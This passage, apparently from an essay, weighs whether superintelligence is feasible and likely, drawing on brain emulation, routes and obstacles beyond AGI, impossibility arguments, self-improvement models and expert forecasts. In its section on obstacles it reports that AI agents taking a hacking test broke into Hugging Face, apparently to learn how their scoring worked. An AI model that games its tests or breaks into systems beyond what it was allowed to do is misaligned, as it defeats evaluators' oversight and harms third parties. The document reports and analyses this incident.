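People could not find such a machine simply by repeating the search. On Snyder-Beattie and Dewey's assumptions, finishing it within a year would take about 10⁴⁰ calculations per second. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. At the 10¹² operations per joule that Sharma assumes for real AI work, Colossus 2 performs about 10²¹ operations per second. It would need about 10¹⁹ years to finish the search, or 700 million times the age of the universe.

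Faster chips would not close this gap. Even spread over a century, with every calculation erasing just one bit, the work would produce more than twice the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The estimate also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which a simulation would have to include in some form.

Any practical version would therefore have to skip nearly all of the search. That may be possible, since most of the neurons in the estimate belong to very small animals, such as insects and worms. But to fit the work into one year at Colossus 2, shortcuts would have to reduce it by a factor of 10¹⁹, and nobody knows whether they could.

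Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a different worry in 2012, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they would see the same history whether evolution produces intelligence on one Earth-like planet in 10 or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In the second case, the existence of the human brain is almost no evidence that a search like evolution would succeed again.

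Other animals provide some evidence that is not distorted by this selection effect. Octopuses, crows and elephants developed their abilities on separate branches of the family tree, and people would be here to ask the question even if octopuses had never become intelligent. Several very improbable steps are also unlikely to have fallen within the last few million years, when human brains grew far larger than those of other apes. On the rare planets where all such steps happen in time, they tend to be spread over the whole period available. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

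Octopuses are not evidence about the last stage, from clever animal to scientist. All these animals also inherited nerve cells from distant ancestors, so the origin of nerve cells could still have been a freak accident. But engineers don't have to repeat it. Even if brains evolve on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, engineers can study the eight billion human brains that now exist.

### Copying a brain

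Whole-brain emulation would copy a brain that evolution has already produced, without repeating evolution's search. Technicians would preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to trace every connection, work out from the images how each cell behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. In principle, nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can photocopy a page without being able to read it.

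Researchers have made wiring maps of several small brains and of small pieces of larger ones:

| Animal | Year of the map | What it covers | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | whole nervous system | 302 neurons |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | whole brain | 3,000 neurons |
| Adult fruit fly | 2024 | whole brain | 139,000 neurons, 50 million synapses |
| Human | 2024 | a cubic millimetre of cortex | 57,000 cells, 150 million synapses |
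| Mouse | 2025 | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 200,000 cells, 500 million synapses |

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many as an adult fly's. Imaging one sample of human brain tissue produced 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Imaging a whole human brain at the same resolution would produce more than a million times as much.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of the adult fly's brain into a simple working model in 2024. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. But it treated all neurons as alike except for their connections, and it could not learn. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse cortex of almost 10 million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from general data about mouse brains rather than copying a particular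 mouse's brain.

A wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its map forty years ago, but no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals that drift between cells change their behaviour. To emulate a human brain, researchers would also need a way to get this information for 10¹⁴ synapses or more. The emulation would at first be only as clever as the person it copied, and would surpass people by running faster or in many copies.

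### Four routes beyond the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, none of which involves copying a brain. They also report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard methods are not enough to reach AGI without additions such as the ability to keep learning after training.

One route is to use more computing power, more data and larger models. Even if no single model got past the human level, companies could run more and more copies. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run grows about 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 human-level systems into more than 15 million in three years. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of such systems, each running much faster than a person, would not amount to superintelligence. The main uncertainty on this route is whether the supply of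 money, chips and energy can keep growing for long enough.

New methods are harder to forecast. Genewein and colleagues distinguish extensions of current methods, such as better memory, from departures, such as hardware that works more like neurons. They expect researchers to look for departures mainly once extensions stop working.

Many AGIs could also form a superintelligent group. A human company needs layers of managers partly because its chief executive can only talk to a few people each day, while an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But human groups gain from their members' different knowledge as well as from dividing up the work. Today's AI groups mostly consist of similar models with different instructions, and it is an open question how much such a group can gain beyond speed.

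In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of it with the ways in which humans became more capable:

- Better code, chips and designs correspond to genetic evolution, except that engineers can change them far faster than genes change.
- Reusable results, such as proofs, software and training data, correspond to culture. AlphaZero improved in this way, because each version learned from games that earlier versions had played.
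- Specialisation corresponds to the division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, even with every physics book at hand.

### Seven obstacles

The same study lists seven obstacles that might slow progress from AGI to superintelligence or stop it altogether:

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | Proposed counter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | good new text runs out, perhaps this decade | simulations, practice against other AI systems, carefully improved AI output |
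| Cost | money, chips, energy or raw materials can't keep up | income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Method | large pretrained networks turn out to be insufficient | extensions or replacements, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | each advance takes more effort than the last | large numbers of artificial researchers, better choice of experiments |
| Abstraction | models can't form new concepts from raw data | groups of AI systems, or models that learn by interacting with the world |
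| Evaluation | nobody can test general ability above the human level fast enough | AI that writes tests and helps people judge results |
| Deliberate slowdown | accidents, misuse or public opposition lead governments to limit progress | economic pressure and competition between countries |

The last counterargument is a prediction about politics, and many people would not welcome it. Deliberate slowdown differs from the other obstacles because it concerns what people choose to build rather than what they are able to build.

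The data obstacle looks manageable in some subjects but not in others. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. They do better if a company uses computing power to improve the output before training on it. This is easiest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the results, and harder for something like a business plan, which nobody can check as well.

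As evidence that research gets harder, Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that keeping up the steady growth in the number of components on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months. This is a good answer for the thinking involved in research, but AI researchers, human or artificial, also need computers for their experiments, and 18 times as many researchers sharing the same computers would not get 18 times as many results.

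Evaluation may be the most serious practical obstacle to self-improvement, because a process that can't tell better systems from worse ones can't reliably improve them. Powerful systems also look for weaknesses in their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the scoring program worked. Genewein and colleagues doubt that such cases are isolated bugs. Automatic tests check for behaviour their designers expected, so a group of agents that searches hard enough can find behaviour the designers didn't anticipate.

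### A proof that learning is intractable

None of these obstacles proves that people can't build human-level AI, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be computation, so they do not dispute that a machine could think in principle. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle to argue that this doesn't make such a machine possible in practice.

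Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect records of what people do in different situations, and she can freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves roughly as people do.

"Roughly" is a very low standard here. Suppose that 5 out of 100 possible behaviours would suit a situation. Someone choosing at random picks a suitable one 5 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do noticeably better:

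Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of suitable behaviours, and B is the set of all behaviours. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no efficient method can do this, because it would also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

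1. In the known problem, someone receives samples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The task is to say which.
2. Suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give them to her method.
3. If a short program predicts every label, her method will find a program that beats the coin. If no short program does better than the coin, it won't.
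4. Testing her program therefore solves the known problem efficiently.
5. Nobody can solve that problem efficiently (on the usual assumption that P and NP differ), so Ingenia has no such method.

They conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which look like minds but are not.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. In the proof, the labelled strings can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, but Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. It could fail on strings from other sources and still be just as useful to her. If the method were required to work on every source, the proof would succeed, but it would only show that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which has been well known since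 the 1980s.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones. These tasks are possible because pictures have a structure that suits particular learning methods. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

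Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they also made Ingenia's task harder by letting the data come from any source. Van Rooij and colleagues might instead argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes functions nobody can learn. But people can do very little of this in their heads, and when they use pen and paper, a record of their steps could make learning easier.

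Guerzhoy's objection to the proof succeeds, though he doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn. Nobody has described human behaviour exactly enough to prove whether it is easy or hard to learn. Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that learn from records of human behaviour, not to brain emulations or to programs like AlphaZero that learn from their own games. A machine could also outperform people without acting like them.

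### Whether complex systems are beyond modelling

The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe have argued since 2022 that AGI is impossible, not merely difficult. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, repeat the argument and reply to critics. They hold that the mind is entirely physical. Their argument has four steps:

1. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
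2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, which keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith base the third step on the idea that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the typical player has about 50 pence.

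Machine learning usually relies on the future resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption fails in the world people live in, so a model's good results on past data don't guarantee that it will do well in the future. They define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, which they say the human brain has.

They also answer the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because it is a physical system. They don't deny that a machine could run such a simulation if it had the right equations and starting conditions. But the machine would need the state of about 10²⁶ particles, together with everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings, and nobody could measure all that.

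Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that the book shows at most that perfect models are out of reach with current mathematics. According to the book, complex systems do not meet the conditions for any known type of model, but this leaves open types that nobody has found yet. Rapaport adds that some of the experts on complex systems cited in the book describe them as algorithmic.

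His better objection is that an AGI does not need a perfect model. A self-driving car doesn't have to avoid every accident to drive more safely than people. He also distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which only requires producing the same results. A machine might match human thinking without reproducing the brain's particles or even its neurons.

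The argument would also seem to rule out human intelligence. A person's brain has no adequate model of the world either, and the world is just as unpredictable for people as for machines. Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains cope by purely physical means, so they need to explain why nothing that people build could cope in a similar way. It isn't enough to say that mathematicians can't write down a full model of a brain, since evolution produced brains without one.

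Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail when given sequences that were not in their training material. The recent proofs of open conjectures are hard to reconcile with this prediction, because nobody had written those proofs before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has strict rules and so is not a complex system in their sense. The two AI-written research papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected fit their view better, but they show only the limits of particular models. Landgrebe and Smith accept that failures on tests do not prove that AGI is impossible.

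### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*, suggests a limit on what models can learn from human writing, called the abstraction barrier. He argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because an agent with experience has to connect symbols to the physical world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that he is mainly arguing against the claim that AI systems can be conscious. The abstraction barrier applies the same reasoning to what these systems can do.

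Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could work out general relativity, since it would lack even the concepts of calculus and universal gravitation. Today's models have those concepts because people discovered them first. If this dependence on human discoveries is a real barrier, a model might become much faster than people and remember much more without ever having a fundamentally new idea.

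But a person shut in a library in 1600 would not have discovered general relativity either, because the discovery required telescopes, clocks and three centuries of measurements as well as new ideas. The example shows that science needs observations, but it gives no reason to think the observer must have experiences. Simple concepts can also come from raw data. In 2012 Google researchers trained a network on unlabelled pictures from online videos, and one of its units came to respond strongly to cats' faces. Lerchner could say that only people can make this unit stand for a cat. That returns to the dispute over Searle's room, but a scientific concept would be useful for prediction whichever side is right.

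In a milder form of the barrier, new concepts would have to come from experiments, so AI systems could discover them only as fast as chemicals react and cells grow. Genewein and colleagues think this could hold back recursive self-improvement. They also think large groups of AI systems might surpass people even if no single system could get past the barrier.

### Whether improvement can sustain itself

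Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Bostrom expressed this as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is how strongly it resists improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could measure, and focuses its criticism on recalcitrance. If R grows as fast as O, a machine that works ever harder on its own design will improve only at a steady rate.

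Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, state the condition for an explosion more exactly. Suppose that capability I grows at the rate

dI/dt = a·Iᵖ

where a is a constant and p measures the strength of the feedback. If p is greater than 1, I becomes infinite in a finite time. If p is 1 or less, it never does. For example, with a starting capability of 1 and a = 0.5 per year:

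| p | Capability after 10 years | Capability after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite after 2 years | |

A small difference in p therefore changes the forecast enormously. Jafari and colleagues also show that limits on power, memory and the speed of moving data can rule out an infinite result even when the feedback is strong. But a superintelligence does not require p to be above 1, since a 22,000-fold increase might be more than enough. The value of p also depends on how one measures capability, and intelligence has no agreed scale.

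In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad made a detailed case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that one slow part of the process can hold up the rest, and that very large increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady gains in performance. On this view p is probably below 1, and people who expect an explosion need much stronger evidence than they have given.

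One reply is that past fields depended on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, while artificial researchers could multiply within months. This answers the point about ideas better than the point about slow parts, because artificial researchers would still have to wait for training runs and for factories to make new chips. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to estimate whether more research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power. Under one of their models it largely can, and under the other it can't.

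Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. It later reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it. Anthropic sells Claude, and outsiders can't check the figures.

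Even if these figures are accurate, they measure how much work Claude does, not how much faster AI improves. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of working time and Claude now finishes that part instantly. If the rest of the work went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. For the improvement to sustain itself, each new generation of models would have to speed up research by more than its growing difficulty slows it down. Jafari and colleagues propose testing this by comparing how fast capability grows at different capability levels. That would require companies to publish consistent measurements over several generations of models.

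## How likely superintelligence is

Step 6 of the six-step argument is that a superintelligent machine is likely enough, and important enough, to plan for. Physics alone can't show that such a machine is likely, because many things that physics permits never happen.

### Possible but implausible

Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who complained about Searle's review, raised this objection in a 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*. He granted that "true AI", the kind seen in films, such as HAL 9000, is not logically impossible, but he called it "utterly implausible". He argued that nobody knows how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. His example of the real state of AI was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because it had absorbed racist abuse from Twitter users.

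Floridi (2022) argues in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* that present and foreseeable machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros always gives zero. This argument depends on what he means by intelligence. If intelligence requires understanding, the starting value may well be zero. But if it means performance, as in Bostrom's definition, a program that supplies key steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far more intelligent than an abacus. Engineers also don't have to understand brains first to build intelligent machines, since brains evolved without anyone understanding them.

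In a debate with David Chalmers, which Brockman moderated and published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people could build conscious, autonomous machines but won't, because it would be expensive and foolish. He compared this to building a bridge across the Atlantic, which he said was possible but won't happen in a thousand years, for the same reasons. He wanted "smart tools", not "artificial colleagues", and in an article from the same year, *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, he described general AI as possible in principle but not desirable.

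Chalmers answered that the incentives favor the opposite outcome. Navigation software at first only showed drivers a route, and then some cars began to follow the route themselves. He expected armies, traders and scientists to hand over decisions in the same way once people became the slow part of the process. The comparison with the bridge is also weak because several companies have named superintelligence as their goal, while none is trying to build the bridge. A tool that outdid people at nearly everything would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition even if it were neither conscious nor autonomous.

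Dennett did point out, however, that the six steps don't show that people will build such a machine, since step 5 says only that they can. And in 2019 Chalmers did not expect human-level general intelligence within 20 years, or superintelligence within 50.

In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues made a harsher complaint, comparing belief in the Singularity to belief in miracles, since both concern events that are momentous, unseen and distant in time. They concluded that believers rely on faith, because they have neither a deduction from secure premises nor adequate observations. They also argued that human-level AI is not certain to come, because human minds might be more powerful than any Turing machine. They are right that it is not certain, but a forecast can be well supported without being certain. Vinge replied that pure deduction is not much use outside mathematics,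 and that planners can instead describe several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

### What trends add to physics

Evidence changes a probability only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance that people will build a superintelligence this century has odds of 1 to 19. If she already accepts that physics permits superintelligence, hearing it again doesn't change her odds. But she might think that machines able to solve open mathematical problems by 2026 were five times more likely if people will build a superintelligence this century than if they won't. Learning of such machines should then raise her odds to 5 to 19, or about 21 per cent. The factor of five is invented, and much of the real disagreement is about how large such factors are.

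People who expect superintelligence therefore base their case on current systems and how fast they are improving, as well as on physics. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems in 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take seconds, and they now complete tasks that take human experts hours or days. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, according to the same study.

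This is good evidence against Floridi's abacus. It is weaker evidence for superintelligence, because people can do all these tasks, and the trend might slow near the top of the human range. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests it might slow there because models have less material by the best people to learn from. He also thinks a shortage of computing power around 2028 could hold up progress. Based partly on METR's time horizons, he forecasts a 25 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045.

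### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times with nearly the same questions. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions of the main question. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a capability AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimate when machines will be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

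| Survey | Researchers | 50 per cent chance for every task | 50 per cent chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last of these in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, received answers from 2,052, and then removed those it had invited by mistake.

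These forecasts are about machines that outperform human workers at every task, which is well beyond AGI as this field usually defines it, though people often call them forecasts of human-level AI. Such a machine would even exceed the breadth that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires, since his definition allows a few exceptions. The forecasts fall short of his definition only because they don't require the machine to outperform people by a large margin.

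The two columns contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better can also do every occupation better. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. Different people answered the two versions, but their opinions can hardly differ by that much, so most of the gap must come from the wording. "Every occupation" may make people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or judge, that seem hard to automate. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

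The form of the answer requested has a smaller effect on forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and others for the chance by a given year. The second group tends to give later forecasts.

The same survey answers can give different headline dates, depending on how an analyst combines them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst has to fit a smooth curve to each person's few points and then merge the curves. Suppose that five people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 95, 90, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. An analyst who uses the mean gets 51 per cent and will report an even chance just before 2040, while one who uses the median gets 40 per cent and will report a later date.

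### Questions about superintelligence itself

A few surveys have covered what comes after human-level machines. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, first published in 2016, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report answers that 170 of 549 invited experts gave in 2012 and 2013. The questions were about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance of such machines between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

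They then asked respondents to suppose that these machines exist, and to estimate the chance that other machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next two years and within the next thirty. The median answers were 10 per cent and 75 per cent. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 per cent and 50 per cent. Most of the other respondents had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, where many people take superintelligence seriously.

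AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains a similar question, about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" following high-level machine intelligence. The median was 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. Combining this with the same survey's even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059 gives

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

or about a 30 per cent chance of vastly better machines by 2089. The true implication is somewhat higher, because high-level machines might also arrive after 2059 and improve quickly. But medians from a crowd don't multiply exactly, and AI Impacts allowed "vastly better" to mean vastly cheaper. A machine that did everything slightly better than people for a thousandth of the price would count, although it would not be superintelligent.

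The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined superintelligence as AI that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9 per cent (about six people) said it already exists, 20.6 per cent expected it in six to ten years and 12.7 per cent thought it might take more than 25. For AGI, 66 per cent said that it already exists or will within five years, but 52.4 per cent also said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some respondents must expect that breakthrough within five years.

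### Professional forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts, economists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For this question, AGI meant a commercial system that does two things:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
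- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median of 2047.

Newspapers are likely to report the date without the condition that AGI arrives at all. An 80 per cent chance that AGI ever arrives, combined with a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050 if it ever does, gives only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional chance does not reach 50 per cent until around 2057.

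Panellists were also predicting each other's opinions. Researchers already dispute whether AGI exists, so the panel could disagree even about a machine that met the definition. In an earlier round, a similar question asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as a 23 per cent probability of the scenario. *Introducing LEAP* records the institute's correction after criticism. The expected share and the probability can differ greatly, because someone sure that the scenario won't happen could still expect 23 per cent of the panel to say that it has.

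The institute asked experts how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, though it did not ask about superintelligence by name. On average, they gave 11 per cent to the top level of the scale, an effect comparable to the rise of humans, and 35 per cent to the level of electricity, the most popular choice.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gave much earlier dates in late July 2026. The median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The earlier milestone requires one system to pass a set of tests, including an old video game and a school mathematics exam. The later one adds harder exams and assembling a model car. Neither requires a machine to beat a top professional in every office job, so the gap between 2032 and 2050 is partly due to different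 definitions.

### Who answers

Only about 10 per cent of the people invited to the latest AI Impacts survey answered it, and they may have been the ones who care most about the subject. AI Impacts checked for this in its 2023 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that most groups responded at similar rates. AI Impacts could compare groups by traits such as seniority or country, but not by opinions that nobody had recorded.

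Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that researchers who choose AI as a career may be more optimistic about it than others. But Portfolio notes that staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Including them could change the forecast dates considerably. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

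Anthropic's staff see new models before anyone else does. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for jobs there, and the staff work on tasks that AI does unusually well. The survey can't show how much each of these factors explains their answers.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Famous predictions about AI have mostly been too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website that grades well-known claims about AI, had settled five of its eleven predictions by 4 September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site selects the best-known predictions, which are likely to be bolder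 than most.

Panels seem to err in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked experts to forecast the length of the tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so most of the expected rise had already happened with more than seven months of the year left.

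Experts have also disagreed widely about what AI will achieve in mathematics. In 2025 a quarter of the panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, while another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year later, though people could still dispute whether AI solved it. Even a clear success would not prove the lower estimates wrong, since things with a 30 per cent chance happen often.

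Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task fell from 45 years away to 18. Good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds, because if they could, they would already have done so. The forecast moved earlier three times in a row, which suggests that researchers have been too slow to revise it. This isn't conclusive, because the date moved most in 2023, when AI Impacts widened its sample from two conferences to six conferences and journals, so part of the shift may reflect who was surveyed.

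### Multiplying the steps

A person who distrusts surveys can estimate the chance of each step in the argument and multiply the estimates. Suppose a believer and a sceptic both accept that "more intelligent than people" has a clear meaning. The figures below are made up, and each is the chance that a step is true if the earlier steps are.

| Step | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Matter other than brains can do what brains do | 0.95 | 0.8 |
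| 3. Brains are far from the physical limits | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4. More computation, rightly organised, gives more intellect | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5. People can find and build such a machine | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| All four | 0.59 | 0.03 |

If a physicist proved step 3 beyond doubt, the believer's result would rise from 59.3 to 59.9 per cent and the sceptic's from 3.17 to 3.20 per cent. The changes are small because both already accepted the step.

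The believer's result is almost 19 times the sceptic's. Step 5 accounts for a factor of 7, step 4 for a factor of 2.25 and step 2 for a factor of about 1.2. If the believer persuaded the sceptic about step 5 alone, the sceptic's result would rise to 22 per cent. An argument about what people can discover and build would therefore narrow their disagreement far more than another calculation about heat or the speed of light.

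Turning either result into a forecast requires a date and the chance that people who can build the machine will choose to do so. If Dennett's doubts lead the believer to put that chance at one half, the believer's 59 per cent falls to about 30 per cent.

The product also leaves out the chance that the machine arrives even though the argument fails. If the sceptic gives superintelligence a 10 per cent chance in all the cases where some step is false, the total is

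0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1 ≈ 0.13

which is four times the product alone.

### Why long chains come out too low

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him about an even chance at each, or roughly 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. One surprise doesn't show that the estimate was bad, but there is good reason to suspect it was. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fifth should be better than they first looked.

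The same can happen with step 5. Someone who would give it 70 per cent as a whole might split it into the six technical obstacles that Genewein and colleagues list, from data to evaluation, and give researchers a 90 per cent chance of overcoming each. The product is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, so splitting the step has lowered the estimate without any new evidence. If researchers have already found enough data, money and better methods, they are probably also good at writing tests, so their chances of overcoming the later obstacles should be higher than 90 per cent. People tend to judge each obstacle as if researchers had not yet overcome the others, and they hesitate to write down 99 per cent even when they should.

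Listing many ways to build superintelligence can make it seem more likely than it is. If each of four routes has a 20 per cent chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. But all four need chips, energy and money, so a shortage could stop them together. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 20 per cent.

One check is to estimate the final probability directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Someone who estimates 40 per cent directly but gets 3 per cent by multiplying has inconsistent estimates, and has to decide which to change.

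## Whether superintelligence should guide planning

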